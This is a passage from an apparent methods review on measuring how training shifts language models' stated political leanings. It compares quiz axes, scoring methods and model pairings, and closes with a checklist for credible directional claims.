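| Llama 3 8B, social | 3.3 toward authority | 2.2 toward progress | 16.4 toward progress, 11.3 toward authority |
| Llama 3 70B, social | 1.6 toward authority | 5.9 toward progress, 0.7 toward authority | 0.1 toward progress, 5.4 toward authority |

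All six economic shifts were to the left. On social questions, the direction depends on what the researcher calls left. On the Political Compass's single social axis, the models moved toward the authoritarian end. The other two quizzes separate authority from cultural progress, and on them, the chat models were usually both more progressive and more authoritarian than the base models. A researcher might therefore report a conservative social shift from the compass alone or a left-wing shift from the progress axes alone.

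The name of an axis can mislead readers about what it measures. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared 26 chat models, the compass's social scores had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' authority scores (0.03) but correlated fairly strongly with its progress scores (0.72). The economic scores of the three quizzes correlated at about 0.9, so economic shifts are easier to compare across studies than social ones.

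The sizes of the shifts are less reliable than their directions, even on economics. The 8B model moved about 2% of the compass's scale but 21% of 8Values'. Taking only the most probable answer may contribute to this difference, because a slight preference for one option can then decide a whole questionnaire.

The scoring method can also affect a model's score more than the training does. In a separate part of the study, the chat version of Llama 3 8B wrote out its answers to the compass ten times and averaged −3.7 on the economic axis. When the researchers used its most probable answers instead, it scored −1.0. This 2.7-point gap is about seven times the measured shift from the base model. Comparing the base model's most probable answers with the chat model's written ones would therefore have shown a large leftward shift, mostly caused by the change in scoring method.

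### Which comparisons cancel the most error

The more two versions of a model have in common, the more error a comparison should cancel. That suggests the following order, from most to least:

| Comparison | What the two versions share | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Left-tuned and right-tuned copies of one model | Starting model, training method, style of data | One dataset is more partisan; training runs differ by chance |
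| Successive checkpoints | All the training up to the earlier one | Ability or willingness to answer changes between them |
| Base model and chat model | Pretraining | Random answers, answering habits and refusals differ |
| Different companies' models | Only the questionnaire | Any error specific to one of the models |

Experiments with deliberately tuned copies mostly support giving shifts priority over positions. Both of Terry's sports-team models seemed to have changed their politics compared with the original, but they had moved in much the same way, which correctly suggests that the choice of teams had little to do with the change.

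When Graham and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 3 12B on economics, the left-wing and right-wing copies ranked in the same order in free text and forced choice, but the right-wing and balanced copies did not. The right-wing and balanced copies had as much in common as the left-wing and right-wing copies did, so even a well-designed comparison cannot reliably order two copies when the difference between them is too small.

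This design can show that the political content of the training data shifted a model's stated opinions, but not which way a company's ordinary post-training shifts them.

Comparing checkpoints comes closer to answering that question, but how much measurement error cancels out depends on which checkpoints researchers compare. In Bhatia and colleagues' study, the clearest change during supervised fine-tuning had mostly happened by around the first checkpoint. During that period the model is also learning to answer questions, so this comparison has the same weaknesses as comparing a base model with a chat model. Comparing a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after preference optimisation is more reliable, because both versions can already answer questions.

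The evidence on base and chat models is mixed. Faulborn and colleagues found a leftward shift from base to chat models across model families and introductions, even though the two surveys ordered 15% to 20% of all pairs of models differently. Comparing a base model with its chat version may therefore be more reliable than comparing models from different companies. This could be because the distance between a base model and its chat version was often larger than the distance between two chat models, and larger differences are less likely to disappear when the questionnaire changes. A fair test would compare pairs that are equally far apart, which none of these studies does.

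The order of the last two rows can also reverse. Two chat models from different companies may both answer nearly every question coherently, while a base model guesses on most of them. The difference between the two chat models is then probably measured more reliably than the difference between the base model and its own chat version, even though the latter two share a pretraining run. However, the difference between the two companies' models doesn't show what training did.

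### A checklist for directional claims

A claim that training moved a model left or right is credible if the researchers have done the following:

1. They gave both versions the same questions, wording and answer format, and scored both in the same way.
2. They changed the order of the options and reversed the meaning of the statements, and reported how consistent each version was under both changes.
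3. They reported refusals and neutral answers separately, and found the same direction on the questions that both versions answered.
4. They checked that the earlier version was not already near the end of the scale.
5. They found the same direction on at least two different instruments, one of them using free text, and specified whether the shift was economic, cultural or about authority.
6. They varied the apparent asker, or limited the claim to the kind of prompt they used.
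7. For fine-tuned models, they used several training runs and a control trained on matched neutral data.
8. They estimated how large a false shift the remaining errors could produce, and found that the measured one was larger.
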